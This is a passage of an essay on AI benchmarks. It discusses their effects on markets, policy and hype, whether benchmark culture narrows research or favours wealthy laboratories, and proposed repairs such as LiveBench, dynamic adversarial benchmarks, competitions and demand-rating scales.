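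Other news makes even this comparison uncertain. Companies were reporting earnings during both periods. In July 2026 investors were also revaluing semiconductor shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again. Taboga does not try to separate these effects and presents the figures as descriptions, not estimates of what the models caused.

Cheap models have not reduced demand for chips so far, contrary to expectations. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. In this case, news that AI was improving had made investors too pessimistic about chipmakers.

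Looking at many releases reduces the influence of any one piece of unrelated news. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) examined 29 releases from five leading developers. They ranked companies by how closely their share prices had moved with growth in AI use, then compared the most exposed fifth with the least exposed fifth. Over the five days around a release, the most exposed fifth gained 1.7% more. After they adjusted for other known influences on share prices, the difference was 0.9%, which is significant only at the 10% level.

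Some of the 1.7% would probably have happened anyway, since the most exposed companies also did better by about 0.34% a week when no leading developer released a model. The gap had also begun to open before the release dates. Investors may have expected the releases or heard about them early, but the gap could also reflect an unrelated trend. A release brings new products, prices and publicity along with its scores, so Borri and colleagues can't say which of these investors responded to.

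*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) looked at US government bond yields around 47 model releases and comes closer to testing the effect of the scores themselves. Yields typically fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the release of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, which anyone can download. But the reaction didn't differ meaningfully between models with high and low ratings on LMArena.

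This counts against the idea that higher scores drive the market's response, but not decisively. With only 47 releases, the study could miss a moderate effect. It also used ratings from August 2025 for models released as early as 2022. Investors may react to how surprising a score is rather than how high it is. Bond yields reflect expectations about the whole economy, so excitement about one company might not move them.

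### Mythos and the policymakers

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The company said the model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that officials in several countries met with banks to assess the risk, and that by early May the White House was considering rules for releasing new models.

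This is good evidence that policymakers respond quickly to a developer's announcement. It's weaker evidence about benchmarks, since the flaws Mythos found in real software were alarming without any test score. The details also varied between press reports. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) said Anthropic had warned of tens of thousands of bugs, while Insurance Journal wrote six days later of thousands of vulnerabilities.

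Policymakers also had evidence from outside Anthropic. The AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model a step up from earlier ones. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research group IAPS, cited both Anthropic's results and independent ones when it called for urgent government action.

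In May, Insurance Journal reported that some security specialists thought the wider reaction was overblown. Axios noted that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was just as good as Anthropic's model at finding bugs and writing code to exploit them. If a rival model could do the same without causing a disaster, Anthropic might have exaggerated the danger.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and assessed two skills separately. Mythos Preview was a real advance in writing exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

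Part of the scepticism came from the benchmarks. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several of the tests were also nearly saturated, so they couldn't show how far ahead the later version was, though newer and harder tests did. Saturation is usually a reason to doubt a company's claim to lead, but in this case it hid a real lead.

It was less clear whether Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In April, 21 organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 average, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their software, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's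 advantage in searching for flaws probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging which flaws were serious than in finding more of them.

The announcement and the sceptics were both partly right. Mythos brought a large improvement in writing exploits, which anyone who dismissed it as hype in May would have missed. Epoch AI thought that if such abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

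### When users are disappointed

At a conference in 2026, Nick Heiner of the evaluation company Surge described how the cycle ends (Heiner, 2026, *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?*). A developer announces a model with impressive charts, people try it and find it worse than they expected, and they accuse the developer of "benchmaxxing", or training for the tests at the expense of what users want. Meta's Llama 4 is the best-known example.

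Heiner also suggests that people keep relying on doubtful rankings because it takes time and expertise to judge how well a test is designed, while anyone can recognise a popular leaderboard. People have bet millions of dollars on LMArena's rankings in prediction markets, but a gambler can bet on which model will rank first without believing that the ranking means anything.

Complaints about individual models don't show that people are disappointed in AI generally. Taboga estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, rose about a hundredfold, from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. This overstates the growth in satisfied users, because newer models use more tokens for each task and people may keep using a tool that falls short of its advertising. Still, the increase doesn't look like the collapse of interest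 expected in a full hype cycle.

### Tests as a restraint on claims

Charles Wayne's shared tests of the 1980s were partly a response to unsupported claims about speech recognition. Campolo connects them with the historian Theodore Porter's study of the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose engineers adopted cost-benefit analysis when political opponents stopped trusting their judgement, not because they naturally preferred numbers. Benchmarks similarly gave researchers a way to show progress to distrustful funders.

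Benchmark scores can still limit hype, because other people can check them. Martínez could show what was wrong with the claim that GPT-4 scored in the "top 10% of test-takers" because the exam had a scale and a pass mark, and the original researchers had published their methods and data. A claim that GPT-4 "thinks like a lawyer" would have been much harder to correct. The maker of a test can also expose an inflated result, as LMArena did when it ranked the public version of Llama 4 far below the experimental one.

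However, the old arrangement worked because a neutral examiner chose the test and scored every team. In a release announcement, the company chooses the tests, often runs them itself and sometimes owns them (OpenAI owned most of FrontierMath). It can also leave out a bad result, which Wayne's teams could not do. The AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos are closer to the old arrangement because an outsider chose what to measure and reported the result.

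### Do the scores cause the hype?

There is evidence for each step from announcement to disappointment, but it comes from different cases. The bar exam shows how a score became a misleading headline, DeepSeek shows that investors can react strongly to a release, and Mythos shows that governments can respond within weeks. Nobody has followed one score through all these steps and measured how much it changed people's expectations.

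Several other causes could produce the same pattern. Organizations can promise too much without citing a benchmark, as the US Navy did with the Perceptron in 1958. People may become enthusiastic after trying a chatbot and notice its scores later. Excitement can also lead to coverage of benchmark scores, since a popular model attracts journalists, who then look for a number to report. And expectations may rise because models have improved, which is hype only if expectations rise further than the improvement justifies.

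An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could randomly assign people to see the same announcement with its benchmark chart, without the chart, or with the chart and a plain explanation of what each test covers, then ask which tasks they expect the model to do well. If the chart affects expectations, the first two groups' answers should differ. Comparing the third group with the other two would show whether the explanation corrects that effect. Researchers could ask the same people again after they had used the model for a month to find out how many were disappointed.

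## Does judging all research by the same tests narrow the field?

A benchmark could be valid, free of leaks and honestly reported, and still do harm if researchers gave up any work that didn't raise its score. Critics worry about three kinds of narrowing: researchers may abandon every method except the leading one, fewer laboratories may be able to afford to compete, and the tests may cover the knowledge and culture of only part of the world. Each can happen without the others. For example, thousands of small teams could all use variations of one method, or three rich companies could pursue three very different methods.

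### How deep learning crowded out its rivals

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks helped turn AI into a deep learning monoculture. They interviewed 45 people, including the officials who brought formal tests to AI research, and searched about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 in 14 leading venues for keywords linked to five approaches. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Publications on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share shrank as the field grew quickly.

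Career incentives are part of their explanation. Once conferences expected record scores, the safest way to get a paper accepted was to slightly improve the current best system. Suppose a small improvement has a 90% chance of working, while a new approach has a 5% chance but would be worth 50 times as much to the field if it worked. The new approach has the higher expected value for the field, 2.5 against 0.9. But a researcher who would get one publication for either success will choose the small improvement.

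Benchmarks widened the field at first. DARPA's 1987 speech contest matched a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a statistical one, a hidden Markov model, from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly that year and decisively the next. Several families of methods then competed for 25 years. Computers were too slow and datasets too small for any of them to pull far ahead, and researchers still valued things besides accuracy. Many papers included a learning curve, a graph of how accuracy rose with the number of training examples, so a method that needed little data could stand out. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced these graphs.

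AlexNet ended this balance without much new theory. It closely resembled a network that Yann LeCun had designed in 1989, but it had eight hidden layers instead of three and 60 million parameters instead of 10,000. Its makers could train a network this large because they used graphics chips, which rival methods couldn't exploit as fully. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a revised version of Koch and Peterson's study, calls the result a "symbiosis". Deep learning beat its rivals on accuracy, and researchers had little besides accuracy to judge the networks by because nobody could easily explain how they worked.

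The publication counts fit this account, but they would look much the same if researchers had recognised a better method. They also depend on how one sorts the papers. "Deep learning" covers networks with very different designs and training methods, so a single growing category can hide a lot of variety. Koch and Peterson say that network design saw essentially no major innovation between 2017 and 2021, but that is a judgement about which innovations count as major, and their publication data end in 2018.

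Koch and Peterson also expect the monoculture to spread to other sciences. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that since 2015 the use of deep learning and AI has grown faster than scientific output as a whole in all four broad domains it covers. Linear and logistic regression, which researchers often use to estimate how one factor relates to another, have stagnated or fallen behind. This shows that methods have changed, but not that benchmarks caused the change. Koch and Peterson use AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, to illustrate what a science could lose. It won a long-running contest to predict the shapes of proteins and largely solved the prediction problem, but biologists came no closer to understanding how proteins fold.

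### A few datasets from a few institutions

Before chatbots became popular, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how heavily researchers relied on the same datasets. They took 26,691 papers on 133 tasks, such as face recognition, from a public catalogue called Papers With Code. For each task they calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

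$$G = \frac{n}{n-1} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the number of times papers used dataset $i$, $n$ is the number of datasets, and $\bar{x}$ is the average number of uses. The coefficient is 0 if papers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. The median coefficient in 2020 was 0.60. A task with four datasets would have that coefficient if one dataset had 70% of the uses and the other three had 10% each. Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, after adjusting for each task's size and age. In the four-dataset example, an increase of that size would mean the leading dataset's share had grown from about 62% to 70%.

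The coefficient can also rise when researchers create datasets that hardly anyone uses. If the four datasets have 70, 10, 10 and 10 uses, and four new ones appear with one use each, the most-used dataset's share falls to 67% but the coefficient rises to 0.77. This may have happened to some extent, because researchers were creating many new datasets and using them less than old ones. But it probably doesn't fully explain the trend, which Koch and colleagues say doesn't depend much on their choice of measure.

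Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other purposes. Only 7.49% of papers on image generation used datasets developed for that task. Across all tasks, datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses. Language researchers borrowed less, and concentration in their field grew more slowly or perhaps not at all, depending on the statistical model.

Bernard Koch said in AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) that the study measured the risk of harm and did not show that any had occurred. The study is also weak evidence about methods, because many methods can compete on one dataset. The pattern it found may have changed, since Baack and colleagues found that AI companies now advertise many benchmarks that no competitor uses.

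### Ideas that score badly at first

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that the main harm of narrowing the field may lie in the future. They start from exaptation, the biological term for a trait that evolved for one function and later serves another. In early mammals, for example, bones that had worked as part of the jaw became part of the middle ear.

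The use of an idea can change in the same way. Bernhard Riemann developed his geometry in 1854 as pure mathematics, and about sixty years later it became essential to the general theory of relativity. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, first appeared in a 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors.

Nobody could have written a benchmark for these later uses, because nobody had thought of them yet. For such an idea to survive until someone finds the use, some people must keep teaching it, publishing on it and getting paid. If every conference and funder relies on the same kind of score, an idea that scores badly may not last that long.

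A new approach also competes against years of work on the leading one, including software, training recipes and carefully chosen settings. Researchers tried to translate text with neural networks in the 1990s, but statistical methods stayed ahead until computers, data and training techniques improved. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the value of neural translation, but they think relying on benchmarks can delay such changes.

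Some of their other examples suggest that good ideas can do well in a field full of benchmarks, though we can't tell from them how many other good ideas failed to survive. In 2014 a conference accepted the paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network creates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The paper didn't claim better images than existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough, but it became one of the most cited in machine learning. The attention mechanism, a central part of today's language models, came out of machine translation, which had used benchmarks for years.

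### Is safety harder to benchmark than capability?

Lotfi and colleagues think this problem is worse for research on whether AI systems are safe, interpretable (people can understand how they work) or aligned with human values. People disagree about what "safe" or "aligned" should mean, whereas the rules of Go are settled before the game begins and whether a photograph shows a bird doesn't depend on who is asking. People therefore have to work out the standard of success for this research by discussion. If researchers settle on the first convenient measure, they may quickly improve scores on it without making systems safer, and stop looking for a better measure.

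Lotfi and colleagues mention a proof that some reasonable definitions of fairness are incompatible. For example, suppose a program checks 100 insurance claims from each of two towns, and 50 are fraudulent in the first town and 20 in the second. In both towns, the program catches 80% of the frauds, and 80% of the claims it flags are fraudulent. It is equally accurate in both towns by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 20% of the honest claims in the first town and 5% in the second.

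| | First town | Second town |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 20 |
| Frauds caught | 40 | 16 |
| Honest claims flagged | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The program treats the towns equally on two measures, but an honest person in the first town is four times as likely to be accused. When fraud rates differ, no program that catches some frauds and accuses some honest people can be equal on all three measures. Whoever writes a fairness benchmark has to decide which measure matters most, however good the data are.

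The contrast between safety and capability is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Testing "mathematical ability" also requires choosing a definition, and some safety questions have factual answers, such as whether an agent deleted files its user had told it to keep. Lotfi and colleagues also say that decades of experience support the link between capability scores and real progress. This claim is more convincing for image recognition than for chatbots, since models with high medical exam scores did little to help the public in the Oxford trial.

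Their warning applies best to broad labels such as "safety". Models that reliably refuse dangerous requests also tend to refuse more of the harmless ones, so a single safety score depends on how its maker weighs unsafe answers against needless refusals. Lotfi and colleagues want researchers to develop measures of safety, but object to using them to determine which research succeeds before anyone has checked what the measures track.

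### Who can compete, and whose knowledge do the tests contain?

In *The Benchmark Trap*, Jason Branford and Angelie Kraft argue that benchmark culture concentrates prestige, citations and public trust in wealthy laboratories. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary institutions can oppress people even if nobody intends it. Researchers everywhere work to improve scores on popular tests, but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Laboratories without enough computing power can't compete for the top places, and even skilled researchers who can compete have little say over which tests count.

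The cost of entry is high. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate of $1 million to $2 million to train Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, from scratch. They also report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on scientific grounds, but in his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems he says he finds it persuasive that they favour big technology companies.

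Benchmarks can also help poorer laboratories. Koch and colleagues note that a rich institution can pay to build a dataset that others then use. A small team doesn't need to be famous to show on such a dataset that its cheap method works. This helps less when a competitive entry requires a huge model, but huge models would favour rich laboratories however they were judged. Branford and Kraft offer no measurements that separate the effects of benchmarks and cost.

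They have more direct evidence about the content of tests. In an earlier study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, Kraft and two colleagues found that several contained a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Most popular language model benchmarks also test only English, and those that cover less common languages are often translated or adapted from English ones. A Hindi translation of MMLU, for example, would still contain questions written for American exams.

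An average score gives developers little reason to correct this. If 95% of a test's questions concern Western subjects, and a model gets 90% of those right but only 50% of the rest, its overall score is 88%. Raising its accuracy on Western subjects by two points adds 1.9 points to the total, while raising it on everything else by 30 points adds only 1.5. Data about underrepresented regions may also be harder to collect, so a developer who cares only about the total will spend money on improving Western subjects instead.

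Branford and Kraft call the situation an avoidable structural injustice. They think powerful companies could change it and have chosen not to, though they don't accuse anyone of designing it. A reader can accept their evidence about Western bias without agreeing that a researcher's difficulty in getting onto a leaderboard is "oppression".

### Has narrowing held AI back?

One objection is that benchmark-driven research has been extremely successful. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that many colleagues looked down on deep learning until it did strikingly well on a benchmark they understood. He thinks they might have taken many more years to accept it without such tests. Researchers had overcome a similar prejudice against the hidden Markov model in 1987.

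Lotfi and colleagues reply that a contest can only pick a winner from ideas that already exist. Neural networks were available in 2012 because a small group had kept working on them for decades while most of the field preferred something else. This is a fair reply to the claim that benchmarks alone explain the success, but it doesn't show that benchmarks now prevent new ideas from appearing.

Predictions that the leading approach would soon stop producing progress have also fared poorly so far. François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that larger training runs had been producing diminishing returns for years. Since their study appeared in 2024, models have learned to play unfamiliar games efficiently and proved famous theorems. These advances didn't come from size alone, but they make it hard to argue that the monoculture has stopped progress in capability. It is more plausible that the monoculture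 has slowed progress on explanation, energy use or safety, because models can become more accurate without improving on any of these.

A second objection is that nobody can observe ideas that were lost. Lotfi and colleagues compare the problem to conservation, where we don't know which extinct species would have been useful but still have reason to protect variety. They add that being wrong would mean some inefficiency, but if they are right, the field may be missing what it most needs.

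The comparison supports protecting some variety, but it doesn't establish how much. Supporters of any neglected idea could make the same argument, and funding all those ideas would take money from work that is already helping people. Historical examples can't settle the matter either, because people remember the ideas that eventually succeeded. Researchers could get better evidence by taking every paper that introduced a new method in a given year, including those with poor scores, and counting how many proved useful over the next twenty years. That would show how often a poor early score was misleading, though it would miss unpublished ideas.

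### Were benchmarks the cause?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, measured the variety of topics in AI papers. That variety grew as deep learning spread into new areas, then levelled off and may have begun to decline. Companies, and elite American universities that often collaborated with them, worked on a narrower range of topics than other organisations. This suggests that industry's interests partly explain why the variety stopped growing.

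The timing also points to causes other than benchmarks. AI researchers used benchmarks for a quarter of a century while several methods flourished side by side, and deep learning took over only when large datasets and fast graphics chips became available. Koch and Peterson accept this and treat benchmarks as one of several causes that reinforced each other. If researchers measure progress by the score on a shared test, a company can turn extra computing power directly into visible progress. That computing power would bring less prestige in a field that also rewarded simple or explainable methods.

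Fields can also narrow without benchmarks. In 1969 Marvin Minsky, one of AI's leading figures, and Seymour Papert published a book attacking Perceptron research. Koch and Peterson say that interest in neural networks then disappeared for many years, well before DARPA introduced its shared tests. *More papers, fewer ideas* describes research in general as converging on similar topics and claims because of how institutions evaluate researchers and journals. If this is right, AI might have narrowed somewhat even without leaderboards.

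Lotfi and colleagues claim only that benchmarks amplify a narrowing that also has other causes. The evidence fits that claim, but nobody has measured the size of the effect. One could compare subfields that adopted benchmarks at different times and check whether the variety of methods in each fell soon afterwards. The comparison would have to account for computing costs, which rose over the same years.

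### Making room for other work

Lotfi and colleagues want to keep benchmarks but reduce their influence on careers. One proposal is for conferences to use several review standards in parallel. Reviewers usually combine their views on novelty, correctness and results into one ranking, which favours papers that do fairly well on everything. The example below shows how that could affect four imaginary papers, with scores out of ten.

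| Paper | Novelty | Benchmark results | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6.5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6.5 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 6.0 |

A conference with two places would accept B and C if it chose papers by their average scores. If it gave one place to the most novel paper and one to the paper with the best results, it would accept A and D. The second method protects the unusual paper but rejects two good all-round ones. Researchers might also learn to make ordinary work sound novel, so the new standard could fall to Goodhart's law too.

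*Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) goes further and proposes judging papers mainly by their ideas, with experiments designed to test each idea. That would rely heavily on reviewers' judgement, which has been wrong before. *Reform Resistance Paradox* cites evidence that journals have rejected, without external review, work that later became exceptionally influential.

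A partial lottery would reduce the effect of such mistakes. Reviewers would first reject papers below a basic standard, and chance would then decide among those of nearly equal merit. Adding reviewers helps when their errors are independent, because the errors tend to cancel out. It doesn't correct a shared habit, and hurried reviewers may all rely on benchmark scores because these are easy to check. A lottery would give a paper they slightly undervalue some chance of acceptance, but it wouldn't help one they rate so low that it never enters the draw.

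Some research funders already use lotteries of this kind. A lottery would also produce useful evidence, because chance alone would decide which papers in the draw were accepted. Researchers could follow the accepted and rejected papers for ten years to see what difference acceptance made, and how often unusual papers from the draw proved valuable. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* notes that causal studies of scientific evaluation are rare.

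Protected venues would give unusual work a place with its own standards. Machine-learning conferences already have special tracks for position papers and new datasets. But a venue can't make anyone use what it publishes, and Koch and colleagues found that many new datasets attracted few users. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish a neglected breakthrough from work that is rightly neglected. They would therefore protect work for a limited time, require it to be excellent by some standard, and then check what came of it.

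Long-term funding would let researchers pursue an idea through years of poor scores, but AI's early history shows how it can go wrong. In 1963 DARPA's predecessor gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology $2.2 million under a policy of funding people, not projects, and a few elite groups received large grants for decades afterwards. According to Koch and Peterson, students of the leading figures were insiders, and grant holders avoided embarrassing one another in front of officials. Some officials lacked the expertise to assess the work and went by how confident or nervous the speakers seemed. A new programme could avoid some of these problems by opening its competition to outsiders and bringing in independent experts at fixed intervals.

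None of these proposals would give a small laboratory more computing power. Publicly funded supercomputers, which Koch and Peterson say are at an early stage, would address that need more directly. To reduce the bias in test content, Koch recommended in his interview with AIhub that governments and companies pay institutions outside the elite, and outside the United States, to create datasets. A really good dataset can cost millions of dollars.

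Branford and Kraft also want communities to decide what a good answer is, and to revise that decision as their needs change. They warn that public voting on models, as in Chatbot Arena, can give companies free labour without giving voters any say over the questions or how the results are used. Locally designed tests would make it harder to compare models worldwide, but a clinic in Kenya choosing a chatbot would probably accept that, because it needs to know how well the model answers its own patients' questions.

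## Can the tests themselves be repaired?

Many of the faults in AI benchmarks come from asking every new model the same questions. A developer can't train a model on questions nobody has written yet, so the obvious repair is to keep writing new ones. Researchers can also try to learn more from existing questions, or use a language model to mark answers that would otherwise need an expert.

### Replacing the questions

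A dynamic benchmark is one whose tasks change or get harder as models improve. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed to limit contamination, with about 1,000 questions, many built from recent material. One task takes the summary of a new research paper, inserts spelling mistakes and asks the model to correct them without changing anything else. Another shuffles the sentences in the plot of a recent film and asks the model to put them back in order. Every question has a definite answer, so a program can mark the responses.

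Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions, starting with the oldest and easiest tasks, so replacing the whole test takes roughly six months. The newest questions stay private for a month. The test has also grown, and by May 2026 *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence* (2026) could use its results for 58 models in seven categories.

Fresh questions probably help. White and colleagues cite studies that found models did far worse on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, when the problems were published after the models' training data ended. The evidence from LiveBench is weaker. White and colleagues report that its first two updates hardly changed the ranking of models, with rank correlations above 0.997. But the first update added 90 questions to the existing 910, and the second replaced 132 of the 1,000. At least 86% of the questions were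 the same before and after each update, so the ranking was unlikely to change much.

Average scores fell by about 1.2% over the two updates. White and colleagues conclude that the test got harder, but the models may also have lost the advantage of having seen the old questions. One could check this with models trained before those questions came out. If their scores fell just as much, leaked answers would not explain the drop.

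The upkeep is modest but continual, because someone has to write about 200 questions a month and run up to 50 models on them. Automatic marking also rules out requests such as "write a travel guide to Hawaii", which have no single right answer.

New questions don't prevent training on the test task. Next month's spelling question will use a different text, but a developer can produce millions of similar exercises by inserting mistakes into any text. Train-before-test addresses that problem more directly by giving every model the same practice. LiveBench has also stagnated, since Akhtar and colleagues found its top models clustered around 79%.

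### Writing questions that the model gets wrong

Earlier researchers had tried to fight saturation by writing new questions that targeted models' weaknesses. Dynabench, a platform that Douwe Kiela and colleagues introduced in 2021, asked people to write examples that a current model got wrong. Developers could train a better model on those examples, and people would then look for the new model's mistakes.

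Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, worked out how much this process can improve models. Their basic version assumes that developers can always train a model that is wrong on at most a small share $\epsilon$ of the data they have, and that annotators then find all its mistakes. The data for the next round are an equal mix of the original data and the mistakes from every earlier round. At the end, the answer for each case is decided by a majority vote of all the models.

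The first few rounds help a lot. If $\epsilon$ is 1%, the first model is wrong on at most 1% of cases. Those cases make up half of the second round's data, so a second model with 1% error overall can be wrong on at most 2% of them. That means both models are wrong on at most 0.02% of all cases. Applying the same reasoning to a third model gives a limit on how often at least two of the three are wrong:

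$$\text{error of the vote} \le 2\epsilon^2 + 3\epsilon^2 + 6\epsilon^2 = 11\epsilon^2$$

The terms are the largest possible overlaps between the mistakes of models 1 and 2, 1 and 3, and 2 and 3. When $\epsilon$ is 1%, the vote is wrong on at most 0.11% of cases.

Progress can stall after three rounds. Shirali and colleagues proved that however many rounds follow, there are problems on which the vote can still be wrong on at least $\epsilon^2/8$ of cases. This happens because later models can fail on cases that earlier models had learned to handle. By the hundredth round, the data consist of 100 parts that count for 1% each, so a model can get one whole part wrong and still have an error of only 1%.

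This is a worst case, and with $\epsilon$ at 1% the lower limit is only 0.00125%, so later rounds could still bring some improvement. To see whether stalling happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a set of images, and SNLI, a set of sentence pairs. On both, the vote's error levelled off above zero, although a perfect score was possible.

Wrong labels worsen the problem, because a dataset built from a model's apparent mistakes will also include faulty questions, as happened with Humanity's Last Exam. Shirali and colleagues proved that if the share of randomly labelled cases exceeds $\epsilon$, those cases can come to make up a substantial part of the data.

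Random labelling errors do much less harm when questions aren't selected in a way that favours mislabelled ones. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a benchmark maker with unreliable annotators should collect one label per question and use the remaining effort to label more questions.

A more complicated design runs the three-round process three times and combines the results. This reduces the error to the order of $\epsilon^3$ but takes nine rounds of human work. Shirali and colleagues also note that earlier experiments with adversarial questions didn't always produce better or more robust models.

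Their theorem concerns models trained on the collected examples, so it doesn't show that LiveBench will stop ranking models correctly. LiveBench uses new questions only for testing and takes most of them from outside sources, regardless of which ones models get wrong.

### Using a test only once

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, recommend a stricter rule than LiveBench's. They would treat a test as leaked as soon as anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet. To get tests that meet this standard, they want researchers to rely on competitions in which many teams attempt a new task at the same time. (They work at Kaggle, the Google-owned company that runs such competitions.)

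In the safest designs, the answers don't exist until entries have closed. In a contest called CAFA 5, 1,625 teams predicted the functions of certain proteins before any laboratory had determined them. The organisers scored the predictions months later against newly published results. The Konwinski Prize applies this idea to the kind of task in SWE-bench. It freezes the submitted models for three months and then tests them on software problems reported in the meantime.

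Hiding a test's answers doesn't always stop entrants from finding them. One Kaggle contest asked teams to find simulated alien signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had processed the files in order of the correct answer and forgotten to reset the timestamps, so entrants could work out the answers from them. Sculley and colleagues say that with thousands of teams looking, someone usually finds such a flaw quickly.

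Sculley and colleagues have less evidence that contest results carry over to real use. Their best example is a contest to predict how fast mRNA vaccines break down. In four weeks, entrants improved on the best existing method by 25%, and their programs also worked on molecules much longer than those in the contest data. But this is one success picked by contest organisers, and Sculley and colleagues say the link with real-world performance needs more study.

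A contest also can't be repeated for a model that comes out a year later. Sculley and colleagues accept this because they think a trustworthy result matters more than a reproducible one. A contest's ranking also reflects the teams' engineering as well as the models they started from. Kaggle's most secure contests run every entry on a machine without internet access, which excludes models that companies offer only as an online service.

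### Rating what each question demands

Even a perfectly secure test usually produces an average score, which is little help in predicting how a model will do on a particular question. A model that scores 79.8% on a mathematics test will probably do better on the easy problems than on the hard ones, but the average doesn't show which problems are easy and which are hard. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this by rating what each question requires.

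They wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person. A separate figure gives the chance that a guess is wrong, such as 75% for a question with four choices. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, used these scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people, averaging 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

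To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues group the questions by level and leave out any that demand more on another scale. They then fit a curve to the share of questions the model gets right at each level $d$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{k(d-a)}}$$

The ability $a$ is the difficulty level at which the model succeeds half the time, and $k$ is how steeply its success falls as questions get harder. The largest version of Llama 3.1 had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower its average to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Unlike its place on a leaderboard, its ability would also stay the same when other companies released new models.

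The ratings can also predict whether a model will get a particular question right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 models, using only the ratings and the guessing figure, and compared these with two predictors that used the text of the question. The table gives the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

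| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Numerical summary of the words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

A benchmark average would score 0.5 throughout, because it makes the same prediction for every question. The ratings have only a small lead on new tasks, but a larger one on new benchmarks. They also need much less computing once the questions have been rated. Training a predictor took four seconds on a laptop chip, while training the language model took 300 hours on a graphics chip.

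Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the work, reports that the method is about 88% accurate on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The closest figures in the 2025 paper are 0.88 and 0.87 for those models, but on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks they fell to 0.83 and 0.82. These figures are the chance that the method puts two questions in the right order, rather than the share of its predictions that are correct.

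The predictions were worse for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, scoring 0.85 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues think predictions get worse on new benchmarks mainly because their questions don't cover enough combinations of demands. Very hard questions were also scarce. Because o1 got 84% of all the questions right, there were few failures to learn from, and today's models would probably leave even fewer. The scales have no upper limit, but someone has to write questions hard enough to reach the higher levels.

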